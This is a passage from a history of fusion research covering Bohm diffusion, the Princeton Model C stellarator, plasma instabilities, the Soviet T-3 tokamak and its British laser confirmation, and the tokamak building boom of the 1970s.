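The argument assumes that the voltages in the plasma fluctuate about as strongly as its temperature allows. Probes in stellarators found fluctuations of that size. If the fluctuations were weaker, the plasma would leak more slowly.

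Bohm diffusion increases as the plasma gets hotter, while classical diffusion decreases. Doubling the magnetic field halves Bohm diffusion but cuts classical diffusion to a quarter. Bohm's formula was bad news for reactor designers, because a reactor needs a high temperature and the stronger fields they could pay for would reduce losses less than classical theory predicted.

### What Bohm's rate would mean for a reactor

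Take a plasma at 10 keV in a field of 5 tesla. With the temperature in electronvolts, the formula becomes D = T/(16B), which is 10,000/80, or 125 square metres per second. The density of a long round plasma of radius a falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in a time

τ = a²/(5.8·D)

where the 5.8 comes from the round shape. For a radius of 2 metres this is 5.5 milliseconds.

Ignition at that temperature, with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, requires a confinement time of about 3.4 seconds, roughly 600 times longer. Making up the difference with size alone would take a plasma with a radius of 50 metres. Making it up with the magnetic field alone would take about 3,000 tesla, far more than any magnet could sustain.

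York's classical formula gives a diffusion coefficient of about 0.0033 square metres per second for the same plasma, and a confinement time of about three and a half minutes. Bohm diffusion is about 38,000 times faster, and Post called Bohm's formula a "dismal law" for fusion. The ratio between the two rates grows as the temperature to the power 3/2, so at 100 electronvolts, with the same field and density, Bohm diffusion is only 38 times faster. An experimenter with a cool plasma would therefore see a moderate gap that becomes a thousand times larger at reactor temperatures.

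### Model C

In *The Evolution of Stellarator Theory at Princeton*, Johnson (2001) recalls that the most restrictive assumption in Princeton's early calculations was a quiescent plasma, in which only classical diffusion operates. The 1954 design for the Model D power station relied on the same assumption. Model C was planned as a quarter-scale prototype of that station.

Spitzer stopped work on Model C when Edward Teller warned that the interchange instability would destroy confinement in a stellarator. He first considered stabilising the plasma with rotating magnets. Johnson, a Westinghouse theorist sent to Princeton, and his colleagues then showed that helical windings could stabilise it by shearing the magnetic field. Work on Model C resumed, partly because the leakage calculations predicted that confinement time would rise as the square of the machine's radius.

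The finished machine was shaped like a racetrack and measured 12 metres around. Its steel vessel was 20 centimetres in diameter, and the plasma inside had a radius of 5 to 7.5 centimetres. The magnetic field was typically 3.5 tesla. The coils needed up to 200 megawatts, which Princeton drew in one-second pulses from three sets of generators, each with a 96-ton flywheel.

Early results from Model C were encouraging. Amasa Bishop, a physicist on the Princeton staff, reviewed them in March 1964 in *Recent developments in Controlled Fusion*. He reported that particles stayed in the machine for several milliseconds, about ten times as long as in the Model B machines, and that the plasma's heat had to be replaced about every 500 microseconds. The new divertor had cut the oxygen in the plasma from about 3 per cent of the hydrogen to less than 0.08 per cent, so impurities no longer explained the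 losses. But particles still escaped several orders of magnitude faster than the classical rate. Princeton called this loss "pumpout", and Bishop wrote that nobody really understood it.

Much of the improvement over Model B came from size. Model C's plasma had two to three times the radius, which alone lengthens confinement four to nine times under either Bohm's formula or the classical one. To tell the two formulas apart, the experimenters had to vary the temperature and the magnetic field. They did so over a broad range, and Stix reports that confinement time was inversely proportional to electron temperature and directly proportional to the field, as Bohm's formula predicts.

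The size of the loss also agreed with Bohm's formula, which gives a confinement time of 0.5 to 1.1 milliseconds for plasmas of Model C's radii at 50 electronvolts and 3.5 tesla. Bishop's figure of several milliseconds is longer, but escaping plasma can turn into neutral gas at the wall, drift back and become plasma again, so the density falls more slowly than plasma escapes. After measuring this recycling, the Princeton group found a loss rate about equal to Bohm's. The comparison comes from *Report from Culham*, Spitzer and Frieman's review of a September 1965 conference in England with 200 physicists from 25 countries.

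Spitzer, who wrote the experimental half of the review, thought the cause of the leak mattered more than its exact rate. Many physicists had suspected that the current used to heat the plasma was disturbing it, so Princeton heated Model C with radio waves tuned to the ions, with waves tuned to the electrons, and then not at all. The plasma leaked at about the Bohm rate each time. This ended the early hope that a plasma in a ring would become quiet once no current ran along the field.

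Heating the plasma despite this leak brought modest gains. Before the radio equipment for heating the ions was installed, Bishop hoped it would heat the plasma above 1,000 electronvolts, or 12 million degrees, even with pumpout. In 1965 the experimenters measured 9,000 electronvolts in some ions trapped in one part of the machine, but by 1969 the average for the whole plasma had reached only 400 electronvolts.

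### Ioffe's magnetic well

Physicists had more success with the violent instabilities, most clearly in mirror machines. In a simple mirror machine the field weakens outwards from the middle of the plasma, which is the condition for the interchange instability. Spitzer recalled that ten years before the Culham conference, nobody could tell whether any existing machine had the instability, and some mirror machines seemed stable.

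The mirror machines seemed stable partly because their vacuum was poor. Cold plasma filled the space between the hot plasma and the metal end walls and tied the field lines electrically to the walls. The lines could not move quickly through the metal, so a bulge of plasma could not change places with the field. A group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow demonstrated the effect with fast electrons in a mirror machine. The electrons stayed in the machine for 160 milliseconds with background gas present, but for only about 0.4 milliseconds with less gas. Experimenters needed a better vacuum because hot ions that take an electron from a cold atom become neutral and fly out of the field. As they improved the vacuum, the interchange instability that the gas had been suppressing appeared.

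By then Mikhail Ioffe had a cure. His group at the Kurchatov Institute placed straight conductors alongside the plasma, with neighbouring conductors carrying current in opposite directions. Their field is weak near the axis and grows rapidly towards the conductors. Adding it to the ordinary mirror field creates a magnetic well, where the field gets stronger in every direction away from the plasma. Switching on the conductors increased the density of the trapped plasma by orders of magnitude, and Ioffe announced the result at the Salzburg conference in 1961.

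At Culham, experimenters reported the same kind of improvement in six mirror machines in the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States. They had filled the machines in several different ways, and on average the density or the confinement time rose about fivefold. Spitzer called this the major milestone of the conference, and it is good evidence because the machines differed so much. He also noted that in the Soviet machine Ogra the oscillations became irregular but did not disappear, and that the wells suppressed some fast oscillations that theory had not predicted they would affect. Part of the gain may therefore have had nothing to do with the interchange instability.

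A magnetic well does not stop particles from escaping through the ends of a mirror machine. Once the sideways losses fell, these end losses became the main problem, and interest in ring-shaped machines grew because they have no ends.

### Tearing modes and drift waves

With the fast instabilities under control, theorists looked for slower ones that could explain pumpout. By Post's estimate, the weaker instabilities took about a thousand times longer to empty a machine than the violent ones, milliseconds instead of microseconds. A steady reactor would need to hold its plasma for tenths of a second to a second or so.

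One group of slow instabilities depends on the plasma's electrical resistance. In a perfect conductor, magnetic field lines move with the plasma and cannot break or join. Theorists had assumed a perfect conductor when they calculated that shear would stabilise a stellarator. In 1963 Harold Furth, John Killeen and Marshall Rosenbluth worked out what happens when the plasma has a little resistance.

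The most important of their instabilities is the tearing mode. In a sheared field, a helical ripple can line up with the field lines in only one thin layer. Relative to the ripple, the lines lean one way just inside this layer and the other way just outside it. The plasma's electrical resistance lets the opposing parts of the field cancel in the layer, and the broken lines rejoin across it to form a chain of magnetic islands, which are closed tubes of field, each wound around its own axis. The islands keep growing because the new arrangement has less magnetic energy than the old one. Heat and particles move easily along field lines, and the lines in an island connect its inner edge to its outer edge, so the field no longer insulates the plasma across the island's width.

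The theory gives the growth time as

t ≈ t_R^(3/5) · t_A^(2/5)

where t_A is the time a magnetic disturbance takes to cross the plasma and t_R is the time the field takes to seep through it by resistance. With a microsecond for t_A and a second for t_R, the mode grows in about 4 milliseconds. As Johnson puts it, these instabilities develop on a time scale between that of the violent ones and that of ordinary leakage. The 1963 calculation also found a slow version of the interchange, in which plasma slips through a sheared field that would hold a perfect conductor.

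Drift waves need even less to start. A drift wave is a ripple that runs around the plasma tube, making the plasma alternately a little denser and a little thinner than average. Electrons are light and quickly run out of the dense parts along the field lines, leaving those parts positively charged. This creates an electric field pointing from each dense part to the thin parts beside it. Together with the magnetic field, it pushes plasma outwards on one side of each dense part and inwards on the other. The outward flow brings denser plasma from the middle of the tube and raises the density on that side, so the dense part moves around the tube.

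If the electrons respond instantly, as much plasma moves in as out. But collisions can delay their response, and so can the exchange of energy between the wave and electrons that travel in step with it. The voltage then lags behind the density, so the outward flow overlaps with the density crests and the inward flow with the troughs. More plasma leaves than returns, and the wave grows. The process requires only that the plasma be denser in the middle than at the edge, as every confined plasma is, so physicists called some of these waves universal instabilities.

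In 1964 Bishop suspected that pumpout had two overlapping causes, universal instabilities when the heating current was high and a poorly centred plasma when it was low. At the Culham conference a year later, Spitzer called the cause "still a mystery". Shear seemed to make little difference to the losses, so he reasoned that if a bulk instability was responsible, it had to be a resistive one. He joked that if theorists kept finding instabilities at the same rate, the next conference would have an even wider choice of explanations. Theorists were better at finding instabilities than at removing them. Furth later said of the machines of the time that "they turned them on and they didn't work worth a damn" (quoted by IFP).

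### Magnetic wells in a ring

In a ring, the field cannot rise outwards everywhere, as it does in Ioffe's magnetic well. But particles move quickly along field lines through strong and weak regions, so the interchange instability depends on the average field along each line. Designers can arrange the coils so that this average increases from the middle of the plasma outwards. This average well should at least weaken the slow, resistive version of the interchange too.

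The simplest way to make one was to put conductors inside the plasma. At General Atomic, Tihiro Ohkawa and Donald Kerst began a programme in 1961 that led to an octopole, a ring-shaped chamber with four metal hoops running around inside it, all carrying current in the same direction. The hoops averaged 125 centimetres across. A plasma gun fired about 10¹⁸ particles into the chamber per pulse, and the plasma spread evenly around the ring in about a tenth of a millisecond.

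Ohkawa and Rostoker describe a direct test of the theory. While the plasma was densest at the bottom of the well, its voltage and density hardly fluctuated. The experimenters then let the currents in the hoops fall, which moved the plasma slowly towards the wall. In some places the density now increased outwards, a condition in which the theory predicts instability. The high-frequency noise started just as the density peak passed the probe.

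Because the plasma was quiet, they could also identify a single instability, which is hardly possible in a fully turbulent plasma. When they weakened the field, a faint oscillation appeared at about a fifth of the frequency at which ions circle the field lines. The existing theory predicted a similar wave at the full frequency, but it agreed with the measurements once theorists included the curvature of the field lines. Adding a weak field of 120 gauss, running the long way around the ring, removed the oscillation.

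Ions stayed in the octopole for about ten times the Bohm confinement time. Metal rods supported the hoops, and plasma that hit the rods was lost. When the experimenters added rods, the ions escaped sooner, and losses to the rods accounted for the measured lifetime to within a factor of two. The magnetic field alone might therefore have held the plasma longer. An independent group at the University of Wisconsin also found that an octopole was free of the violent instabilities.

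Princeton later built the Spherator, which also had a conducting ring inside the plasma and let experimenters adjust the shear and the depth of the well separately. Post describes it as a clear case of stabilisation, because the plasma was quiet at one setting and turbulent and poorly confined at another. Neither the Spherator nor the octopole could lead to a reactor, because a metal ring inside a burning plasma would be hard to support and cool. The octopole's electrons were also at only 10 electronvolts, a thousandth of the temperature a reactor needs.

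### A law of plasma or a fault of machines?

There was substantial evidence that Bohm diffusion was a general law. Ohkawa and Rostoker noted that it had appeared with every kind of heating and at densities from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre, a factor of four thousand. They considered whether it might apply to all ring-shaped systems, which would make a fusion reactor of that type impractical. The measurements available by the end of 1967 compare with Bohm's formula as follows.

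| Experiment | Loss rate compared with Bohm's formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small Princeton stellarators | About three times as fast | Stix |
| Model C, with several kinds of heating and with none | About equal | Spitzer and Frieman |
| Model C, caesium plasma | Bohm diffusion only | Ohkawa and Rostoker |
| Largest Soviet tokamak | About a tenth | Spitzer and Frieman |
| Wendelstein stellarator at Garching, caesium plasma | About a tenth | Spitzer and Frieman |
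| General Atomic octopole | A tenth or less | Ohkawa and Rostoker |

The idea for the caesium experiments came from Spitzer, who in 1951 had proposed testing confinement with a plasma made by some gentle process that would not itself cause instabilities. Caesium atoms give up an electron when they touch a hot metal surface, so the Garching group in West Germany aimed a beam of caesium at a heated tantalum plate inside their stellarator. From the rate at which caesium entered and the plasma's density, they calculated that the plasma was leaking at about the classical rate.

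Princeton tried a similar experiment in Model C and found only Bohm diffusion. The two results are strong evidence against a universal law, because the plasmas were much alike and the machines were different. Ohkawa and Rostoker noted that the German measurements were very sensitive to small errors in the field and to the exact position of the plate, so the accuracy of the magnetic field may have mattered.

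Errors in the field can produce magnetic islands even without a tearing mode, and late in Model C's operation physicists suspected that islands caused its losses. To check, they sent an electron beam around the machine many times and traced the field lines it followed. They found large islands only when they deliberately distorted the field by adding a strong vertical field. Stix concludes that the islands present in normal operation were too small to explain the losses.

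Another suspected cause was the stellarator field itself. Helical windings make the field strengthen and weaken along each line, and slow particles can get trapped in the weak stretches. A trapped particle no longer travels around the tube, so its vertical drift does not cancel out and it can wander far across the plasma. Theorists called these paths super-banana orbits and calculated that they would drastically limit confinement. Johnson gives this as one reason Princeton gave up stellarators, not as a measured cause of Model C's results. Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*, attributes Model C's poor performance to strong turbulence, but nobody has shown which instability drove it.

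Even Bohm's wartime arcs may have leaked for a different reason. In 1955 Albert Simon pointed out that such an arc ends on conducting walls. Electrons can run along the field into one part of the wall while ions cross the field by colliding with neutral gas, and current in the wall completes the circuit. In 2015 Kwan Chul Lee calculated that this process would give a coefficient between 1/40 and 1/13 under Bohm's conditions, a range that includes his 1/16. A stellarator's ring of plasma has no end walls and cannot leak this way, so if Lee is right, the arcs and the stellarators followed similar formulas for different reasons.

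Later evidence suggests that a ring-shaped plasma leaks at Bohm's rate when its turbulence is strong, and a well-designed field can keep the turbulence weaker. Stellarators can also avoid Bohm's rate. Johnson reports that the Garching group's Wendelstein 7-A ran better in 1980 once the current in its plasma was reduced to zero, a result that revived stellarator research around the world. The case against treating Bohm's rate as a law was weaker in 1967, because the caesium plasma was only as hot as a metal plate, the octopole's plasma was cool and thin, and the Soviet tokamak result depended on measurements that many Western physicists distrusted.

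Bohm diffusion counts as a hidden obstacle even though Spitzer knew of it from the start. It had been observed in a device unlike a stellarator, it was mild at the temperatures of the first experiments, and the timetable for Models A to D did not allow for it.

### What happened to the forecasts

American spending on fusion rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but was just under $24 million in 1967, according to IFP. Laboratories that had tried to reach a reactor by building machines went back to basic theory. *Properties and Phenomena*, Weisel's history of American plasma physics, also describes the 1960s as a downturn for fusion research.

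The people closest to the experiments mostly stopped giving dates. In 1964 Bishop wrote that there had been no major breakthrough and that none was expected, though he thought the next several years might be critical. He was confident that physicists could probably prevent pumpout once they understood it. On his chart of the American experiments, the stellarator had the lowest product of density and confinement time.

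Spitzer thought that identifying and controlling one major source of instability every three years or so would be reasonable progress in such a difficult field, but he did not predict a date for fusion power. Calculating one from this rate would have required knowing how many instabilities remained, and theorists were still finding more. Ohkawa and Rostoker went further and wrote that there was "no rational way to predict when or whether" fusion power would be achieved. They argued that the time scale depended on limits physicists had not yet found, and that the experiments would have been unnecessary if those limits had been known.

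Two months later, in February 1968, David Rose, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Science News that fusion was progressing so well that full-scale development could begin within five years. He expected fusion to take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid, which meant between about 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast.

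In 1955 Bhabha had predicted fusion electricity by 1975. Rose's 1968 estimate, 1993 to 2003, was 18 to 28 years later than that, and the expected wait had grown from 20 years to between 25 and 35. The comparison is rough because the two men had different backgrounds and Rose was more specific about the steps. Rose's range includes 2000, the earliest date Teller gave in 1958 for economic fusion power.

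Rose's first step was the risky one, because it made no sense to start full-scale development while the best-studied ring-shaped machines were losing plasma at the Bohm rate. At Spitzer's pace, five years would be enough to deal with one or two more instabilities. Fifty years after Rose's forecast, Temming reported that optimistic estimates put the first fusion plants on the grid no sooner than 2040, a further slip of about 37 to 47 years.

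## The T-3 result and the race to build tokamaks, 1968 to 1978

Physicists stopped treating Bohm's formula as a possible law of nature largely because of the tokamak, a machine that no laboratory outside the Soviet Union had copied. In October 1950 Igor Tamm and his former student Andrei Sakharov, who were both working on the hydrogen bomb, wrote down the principles of a magnetic fusion reactor. According to *Tokamak foundation in USSR/Russia 1950–1990* (Smirnov, 2009), Sakharov had calculated the reactor's size by early 1951. The plasma would form a ring 12 metres in radius, and the tube of plasma would be 2 metres in radius. In a field of 5 tesla, the reactor would burn pure deuterium at 100 keV and produce 900 megawatts.

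Sakharov saw that the field lines could be twisted either by running a metal conductor around the inside of the chamber or by driving a current through the plasma. The second method led to the tokamak, whose name abbreviates the Russian for a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic coils.

### How a tokamak holds its plasma

A tokamak has the same parts as a ring-shaped pinch, but its external field is many times stronger than the field of the plasma current, which mainly supplies the twist. T-3, the machine that changed opinion, had a ring about one metre in radius and a plasma tube about 15 centimetres in radius. The Kruskal-Shafranov limit for a plasma of that size in a 3-tesla field is about 340,000 amperes. At 100,000 amperes, the current's own field at the plasma's surface is 0.13 tesla, less than a twentieth of the external field. A field line at the edge then goes around the ring about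 three and a half times for each turn around the tube, a number physicists call the safety factor, q. The worst kink can grow only if q at the edge is below one, so this plasma has a wide margin.

The current also produces shear. Hot plasma conducts electricity better than cool plasma, so the current concentrates in the middle of the tube. Further out, the same current twists field lines around a wider circle, so the twist is weaker. A line near the centre may go around the ring once for each turn around the tube, while a line at the edge may go around three or four times per turn. Field lines in neighbouring layers therefore cross at an angle, as they did in the stellarators with helical windings. With q above one, each line also spends enough of its length on the inner side of the ring, where the field is strong, to create a shallow average magnetic well.

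A tokamak needs no helical windings, so its field is the same all the way around the ring, and trapped particles do not wander across the plasma as they can in a stellarator. The current in the plasma also heats it. But a transformer drives that current and can do so in one direction for only a limited time, so a simple tokamak works in pulses.

The Soviet group came to these proportions by trial. An early ring called TMP ran at up to 250,000 amperes, though the limit for its size and magnetic field was about 160,000. According to *V. D. Shafranov and tokamaks*, the builders of the next machine, T-1, lowered the current to satisfy the limit, and the plasma became steadier. T-1 started in late 1958 and counts as the first tokamak. Its plasma lost most of its heat as ultraviolet light from impurities, so the group gave the next machine, T-2, a corrugated metal lining that they could bake at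 550 °C to drive out gas. In T-2, radiation carried away no more than 30 per cent of the heating power in stable operation.

The group also tested the limit on T-2. When they exceeded it, the plasma's edge became turbulent and plasma hit the wall. Staying below it improved confinement, but the electrons still reached only 20 to 30 electronvolts, which was ordinary for the time. After the Geneva conference of 1958, Kurchatov asked the designers of T-3 to turn it into a stellarator like Spitzer's, but they persuaded him to keep the current because it heated the plasma.

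A stronger external field helped more. In *Effect of a strong magnetic field on the magnetohydrodynamic stability*, Gorbunov and Razumova (1964) describe raising the field of a small tokamak, TM-2, to 2.2 tesla. The slow fluctuations in its voltage and current fell sharply, and the plasma touched the wall less.

### What the Soviet team reported at Novosibirsk

At the third international fusion conference, held near Novosibirsk in August 1968, Artsimovich's group reported that its tokamaks held their heat 30 times longer than Bohm's formula predicted. The group had claimed a factor of ten at Culham three years earlier.

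Later accounts disagree about the confinement time. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* puts it at more than 10 milliseconds, while IFP gives up to 20 for the same announcement. Reports from the period suggest that both figures are genuine but date from different times. Kadomtsev, a senior Soviet theorist who attended the meeting, summarised it in *Third International Conference on Plasma Physics and Controlled Nuclear Fusion Research* (1969). He reported that the tokamak's plasma had a lifetime of about 10 milliseconds, a temperature of 0.3 to 0.5 keV and a density of up to 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. The 20-millisecond figure appears in a table of new results that Artsimovich presented in the United States in spring 1969. Tuck and Lubkin published the table that June in *Artsimovich Talks About Controlled-Fusion Research*, along with his statement that confinement was now 100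 times better than Bohm's rate.

Dividing each confinement time by its ratio to the Bohm time gives a Bohm time of 0.33 milliseconds for 1968 and 0.2 milliseconds for 1969. The two reports are consistent, because Bohm's formula gives 0.2 milliseconds for a plasma of T-3's size with electrons at 1 keV in a field of 3 tesla, and nearly 0.4 milliseconds at half that temperature. Artsimovich's *Heating of Ions in 'Tokamak' Machines* gives a lifetime of about 50 milliseconds, but this is how long the plasma column lasted, not how long it held its heat.

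The electrons were hotter than the nuclei because the current heated them first, as it had in ZETA. The electrons reached about 10 million degrees, or roughly 1,000 electronvolts. At Novosibirsk the group reported an ion temperature of 420 electronvolts, a little under 5 million degrees. Post later described the 10 million degrees as the ion temperature, which is the one that matters for fusion, so his figure was double the reported one.

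The values in the 1969 table multiply to a triple product of 5 × 10¹⁷ keV·s/m³, about one six-thousandth of what ignition requires. Kadomtsev wrote that the conference had produced "no sensational reports", but he was struck by the steady progress in several kinds of machine at once. He recalled that ten years earlier, a plasma at 10 keV with a confinement time of one second had seemed an almost unrealisable dream.

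### Why Western physicists doubted it

The energy confinement time is the stored heat divided by the heating power. In a tokamak, the heating power is easy to find because it is the voltage around the ring multiplied by the current. The stored heat is proportional to the temperature, so a temperature reading three times too high makes the calculated confinement time three times too long.

The Soviet group inferred the electron temperature from the plasma's pressure. A hot plasma pushes out some of the magnetic field, and a loop of wire around the tube detects the change. This diamagnetic signal measures the total energy of the particles' circling motion, but not how that energy is divided among them. A second method uses electrical conductivity, which rises with temperature. Artsimovich, Bobrovskii and Mirnov (1967), in *Thermal insulation of plasma in the "Tokamaks"*, applied both methods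 to two tokamaks of very different sizes. The diamagnetic measurements implied a lifetime far longer than Bohm's, but the two methods gave significantly different electron temperatures.

Sceptics could attribute the gap to a few very fast electrons. Above a certain speed, an electron collides so rarely that the voltage driving the current keeps accelerating it. These runaway electrons can carry a good part of the energy in a diamagnetic signal while most of the plasma stays cool. ZETA's neutrons had also come from a minority of fast particles, and Western physicists remembered the retraction. Smirnov says that Spitzer had argued before the Novosibirsk conference that the Soviet techniques could not give true temperatures.

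Some physicists also objected to the ion temperature, because they thought the method used to measure it read too high. The method measured the energies of atoms escaping from the plasma. A nucleus in the plasma sometimes takes an electron from a stray atom and becomes neutral, so the magnetic field no longer holds it and it flies out with the energy it had. Physicists in Leningrad had developed the method, and Petrov, in *Leningrad Fiztekh Fellows in the tokamak team of Lev Andreevich Artsimovich (1962–1973)*, recalls that it brought a small Leningrad group into the Moscow team in the early 1960s.

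Artsimovich's group checked the ion temperature using neutrons, the same signal that had misled Harwell. A deuterium pulse produced about a million neutrons, roughly as many as ZETA's best, but the emission lasted 30 to 40 milliseconds and could be measured throughout. From the neutron rate, the group calculated an ion temperature of 300 to 400 electronvolts, and measurements of escaping atoms gave about the same value at each moment. Fast nuclei from an instability would probably not have produced this agreement. The result supported the claim about the ions, but most of the dispute was about the electrons.

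### The British laser measurement

Artsimovich invited Sebastian Pease, the director of the Culham laboratory in England, to send a team to measure the electron temperature. Pease's staff had spent five years developing a thermometer that used laser light. The offer was unusual at the height of the Cold War, because the Kurchatov Institute was also at the centre of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme.

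The method relies on Thomson scattering. The electric field of a laser beam shakes the free electrons in a plasma, which then give off light in all directions. An electron moving towards the detector shifts this light to a shorter wavelength, and one moving away shifts it to a longer one, so the spread of wavelengths shows the spread of electron speeds. For ruby light of 694 nanometres scattered at right angles, the typical shift is about 14 nanometres at an electron temperature of 100 electronvolts and 43 nanometres at 1,000 electronvolts. A few runaway electrons in a cool plasma could not produce the broad spectrum of a hot one. They would add a faint tail far from the laser's wavelength, but the other electrons would still produce a narrow peak.

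The measurement is difficult because the signal is weak. At T-3's density, about one photon in 75 billion scatters in each centimetre of plasma, and a detector catches a small fraction of the scattered photons. It also picks up the plasma's own glow and laser light reflected off the walls.

Culham sent the physicists Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest and Derek Robinson, and a technician, Harry Jones, to the Kurchatov Institute with five tonnes of equipment. In the spring of 1969 they opened the vacuum vessel to fit windows and set up optical benches that would not pick up vibrations. Forrest remembered that technical problems delayed them and that their hosts grew impatient. By early August they had fired the laser into 88 plasma pulses, and most of the temperatures they measured were around 10 million degrees.

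*Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reported electron temperatures from 100 electronvolts to 1 keV, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. The results agreed with those of the Soviet methods wherever the team could compare them directly. The laser had not measured the confinement time itself, but the dispute was over temperature, so confirming the temperature also confirmed the confinement time.

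Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) reported the confirmation alongside new measurements by Tihiro Ohkawa, who had seen classical diffusion in a thin, cold plasma in his octopole. Plasma had escaped more slowly than Bohm's rate in both the hot tokamak and the cold octopole. Artsimovich had already told Tuck and Lubkin that the stellarator's poor confinement "cannot be elevated into a law of nature".

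### Model C becomes a tokamak

In the spring of 1969 Artsimovich advised the Americans to wait one or two years before building tokamaks, until his group was sure of its interpretation. He put pinches squeezed by an external field, the Los Alamos speciality, at the top of his list for the United States. He preferred that countries divide the work.

Other American laboratories were already preparing tokamak proposals, but Princeton, which had the most suitable machine, was not. Its physicists gave many reasons for not converting Model C into a tokamak, and they kept returning to whether the Soviet temperatures were right. Melvin Gottlieb, who now directed the laboratory, changed his mind that summer. The conversion would take about six months, and the result would settle the question.

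News of the laser measurement ended the remaining resistance to tokamaks. Princeton rebuilt its Model C stellarator as the Symmetric Tokamak, which began experiments in 1970. Within months the machine performed better than it had in eight years as a stellarator, and it soon matched T-3.

A tokamak of this size cost about half a million dollars, when the American programme had around 25 million a year, so several laboratories could afford one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Oak Ridge and General Atomic built tokamaks, as did laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. IFP counts 17 tokamaks under construction outside the Soviet Union by 1972.

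The American fusion budget reached 316 million dollars in 1977, about thirteen times its 1967 level before adjusting for inflation. T-3 was only one cause of the increase. Pollution had turned opinion against fossil fuels, many people distrusted fission, and the oil embargo of 1973 made energy a national emergency. But the tokamak gave fusion researchers something definite to propose when funding became available.

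### Heating beyond the current

All these machines faced a limit on how far the current could heat the plasma. The current heats a plasma through its electrical resistance, which falls as the plasma gets hotter. A plasma at 4 keV has an eighth of the resistance it had at 1 keV, so the same current delivers an eighth of the heat. Artsimovich had told Tuck and Lubkin that heating by the current could not take a tokamak beyond several keV and that finding other heating methods was now the main problem.

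The most successful heating method was the neutral beam. Engineers accelerate deuterium nuclei to tens of keV and pass them through gas, where many pick up an electron. The resulting neutral atoms cross the magnetic field in a straight line. Inside the plasma they lose the electron again, the field traps them, and they share their energy through collisions. Princeton and Oak Ridge raced to demonstrate it, and in 1973 Princeton showed clear heating on the ATC, a tokamak it had finished the year before. Soviet physicists tried microwaves tuned to the frequency at which electrons circle the magnetic field lines. In 1973 they heated T-3 with a 40-kilowatt source, and the plasma absorbed at least 30 kilowatts.

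### Post's case for optimism

Richard Post's article of October 1971 shows how the field saw its prospects two years after the laser measurement. Post praised the tokamak even though he led Livermore's programme on a competing design, the mirror machine. He called himself an optimist, but warned that optimism had led to "premature rejoicing" in the past.

He divided the instabilities into two groups. Physicists had suppressed the violent ones about ten years earlier, with magnetic wells and shear. The slower turbulence that had let plasma escape from Model C was "the last hurdle before scientific feasibility", and he thought recent experiments had shown how to control it. He wrote that researchers understood well why they had failed before, and that the remedies still worked in plasmas close to reactor conditions.

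His evidence came from three machines. T-3 confined its plasma for a time within a factor of three of the classical lifetime calculated for a ring. Livermore's 2X, a mirror machine, approached the classical lifetime for its type at nearly 100 million degrees. The plasma in Scylla IV, a successor to Tuck's Scylla at Los Alamos, was hot, dense and stable. British physicists had measured classical diffusion in a similar device.

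The rest of the argument was that confinement time grows as the square of the tube's radius, so a bigger tube can make up for lost confinement. Ignition at 10 keV and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre takes about 3.4 seconds, which is 170 times the 20 milliseconds T-3 reached in 1969. The tube's radius must therefore grow by the square root of 170, or 13 times, to about 2 metres, compared with the 50 metres given by Bohm's formula. Smirnov says that Soviet estimates based on several other scaling formulas also gave a radius of metres, and that this led the Moscow group to start work on superconducting coils, since ordinary ones would use too much power for so large a field.

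The calculation assumes that a plasma at 10 keV diffuses no faster than T-3's did at less than 1 keV. Soviet data supported this over the range they covered, which was well below reactor temperatures, because confinement had not worsened with temperature as Bohm's formula predicted. Post acknowledged that nobody could assume this trend would continue to reactor temperatures, and wrote that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible.

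His claim that physicists understood the losses also had a gap. IFP says that nobody really knew why tokamaks performed so well, and that the Soviet team had followed what worked without a detailed theory. Smirnov writes that electrons carried heat out of the Soviet tokamaks tens of times faster than collisions could explain. T-3 could still have come within a factor of three of the classical lifetime, because in the classical calculation the heavier nuclei carry out about 40 to 60 times more heat than the electrons. If the electrons lose heat tens of times too fast, they lose about as much as the nuclei, and the total loss is only a few times too high. So the total lifetime could be fairly close to the classical value while the losses through the electrons remained unexplained.

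Post expected the first applications of fusion in the 1980s, and its economic and environmental aspects to be "in full swing by 1990". Three years earlier, David Rose had forecast power on the grid between about 1993 and 2003. If they meant the same thing, the date had moved at least a few years earlier, and probably more than ten. "First applications" is vaguer than power on the grid, though, and Post had attached conditions to his date. Even so, one confirmed experiment, T-3, had made the whole field more optimistic.

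### Hirsch aims for breakeven

The strategy changed in 1972, when Robert Hirsch took over the fusion branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He said that he wanted to build a fusion reactor and "didn't want to do plasma physics for plasma physics' sake". He thought American researchers had been too timid and had spent too long on theory. He cancelled several projects that were not making progress and concentrated the money on the most promising machines.

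His main project was the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), a very large machine at Princeton designed to reach breakeven. He wanted it to burn deuterium and tritium because only the real fuel would reproduce reactor conditions, although ordinary hydrogen was cheaper and easier to handle. He also funded a larger mirror machine as a backup, and hoped that one of the two would reach breakeven within ten years, by the early 1980s.

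Artsimovich had likewise told the Los Alamos group that letting theorists dictate the experiments had been disastrous for some laboratories. He advised them to build machines that pushed into unknown conditions and let the theorists explain the results. Designers could now build such machines with some confidence because they had scaling laws. The Soviet group used measurements from several tokamaks to fit formulas for the confinement time in terms of size, field, current and density. It then used the formulas to choose the dimensions of T-10, which started in 1975 with a plasma tube 40 centimetres in radius.

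Europe and Japan also planned breakeven-scale machines, JET and JT-60. TFTR produced its first plasma in 1982, JET six months later and JT-60 in 1985. TFTR never reached breakeven. The Soviet Union planned a breakeven machine, T-20, but did not build it. These plans relied on a rule derived from plasmas of around 1 keV, and theorists had meanwhile found a reason to fear that the rule would fail at higher temperatures.

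### The trapped-ion instability

The fear grew out of theorists' success in predicting the paths of single particles, which they could do very well by 1968. Kadomtsev reported that Gibson and his colleagues in England had followed electrons from tritium decay in a stellarator, and that the electrons could circle it more than ten million times before hitting the wall.

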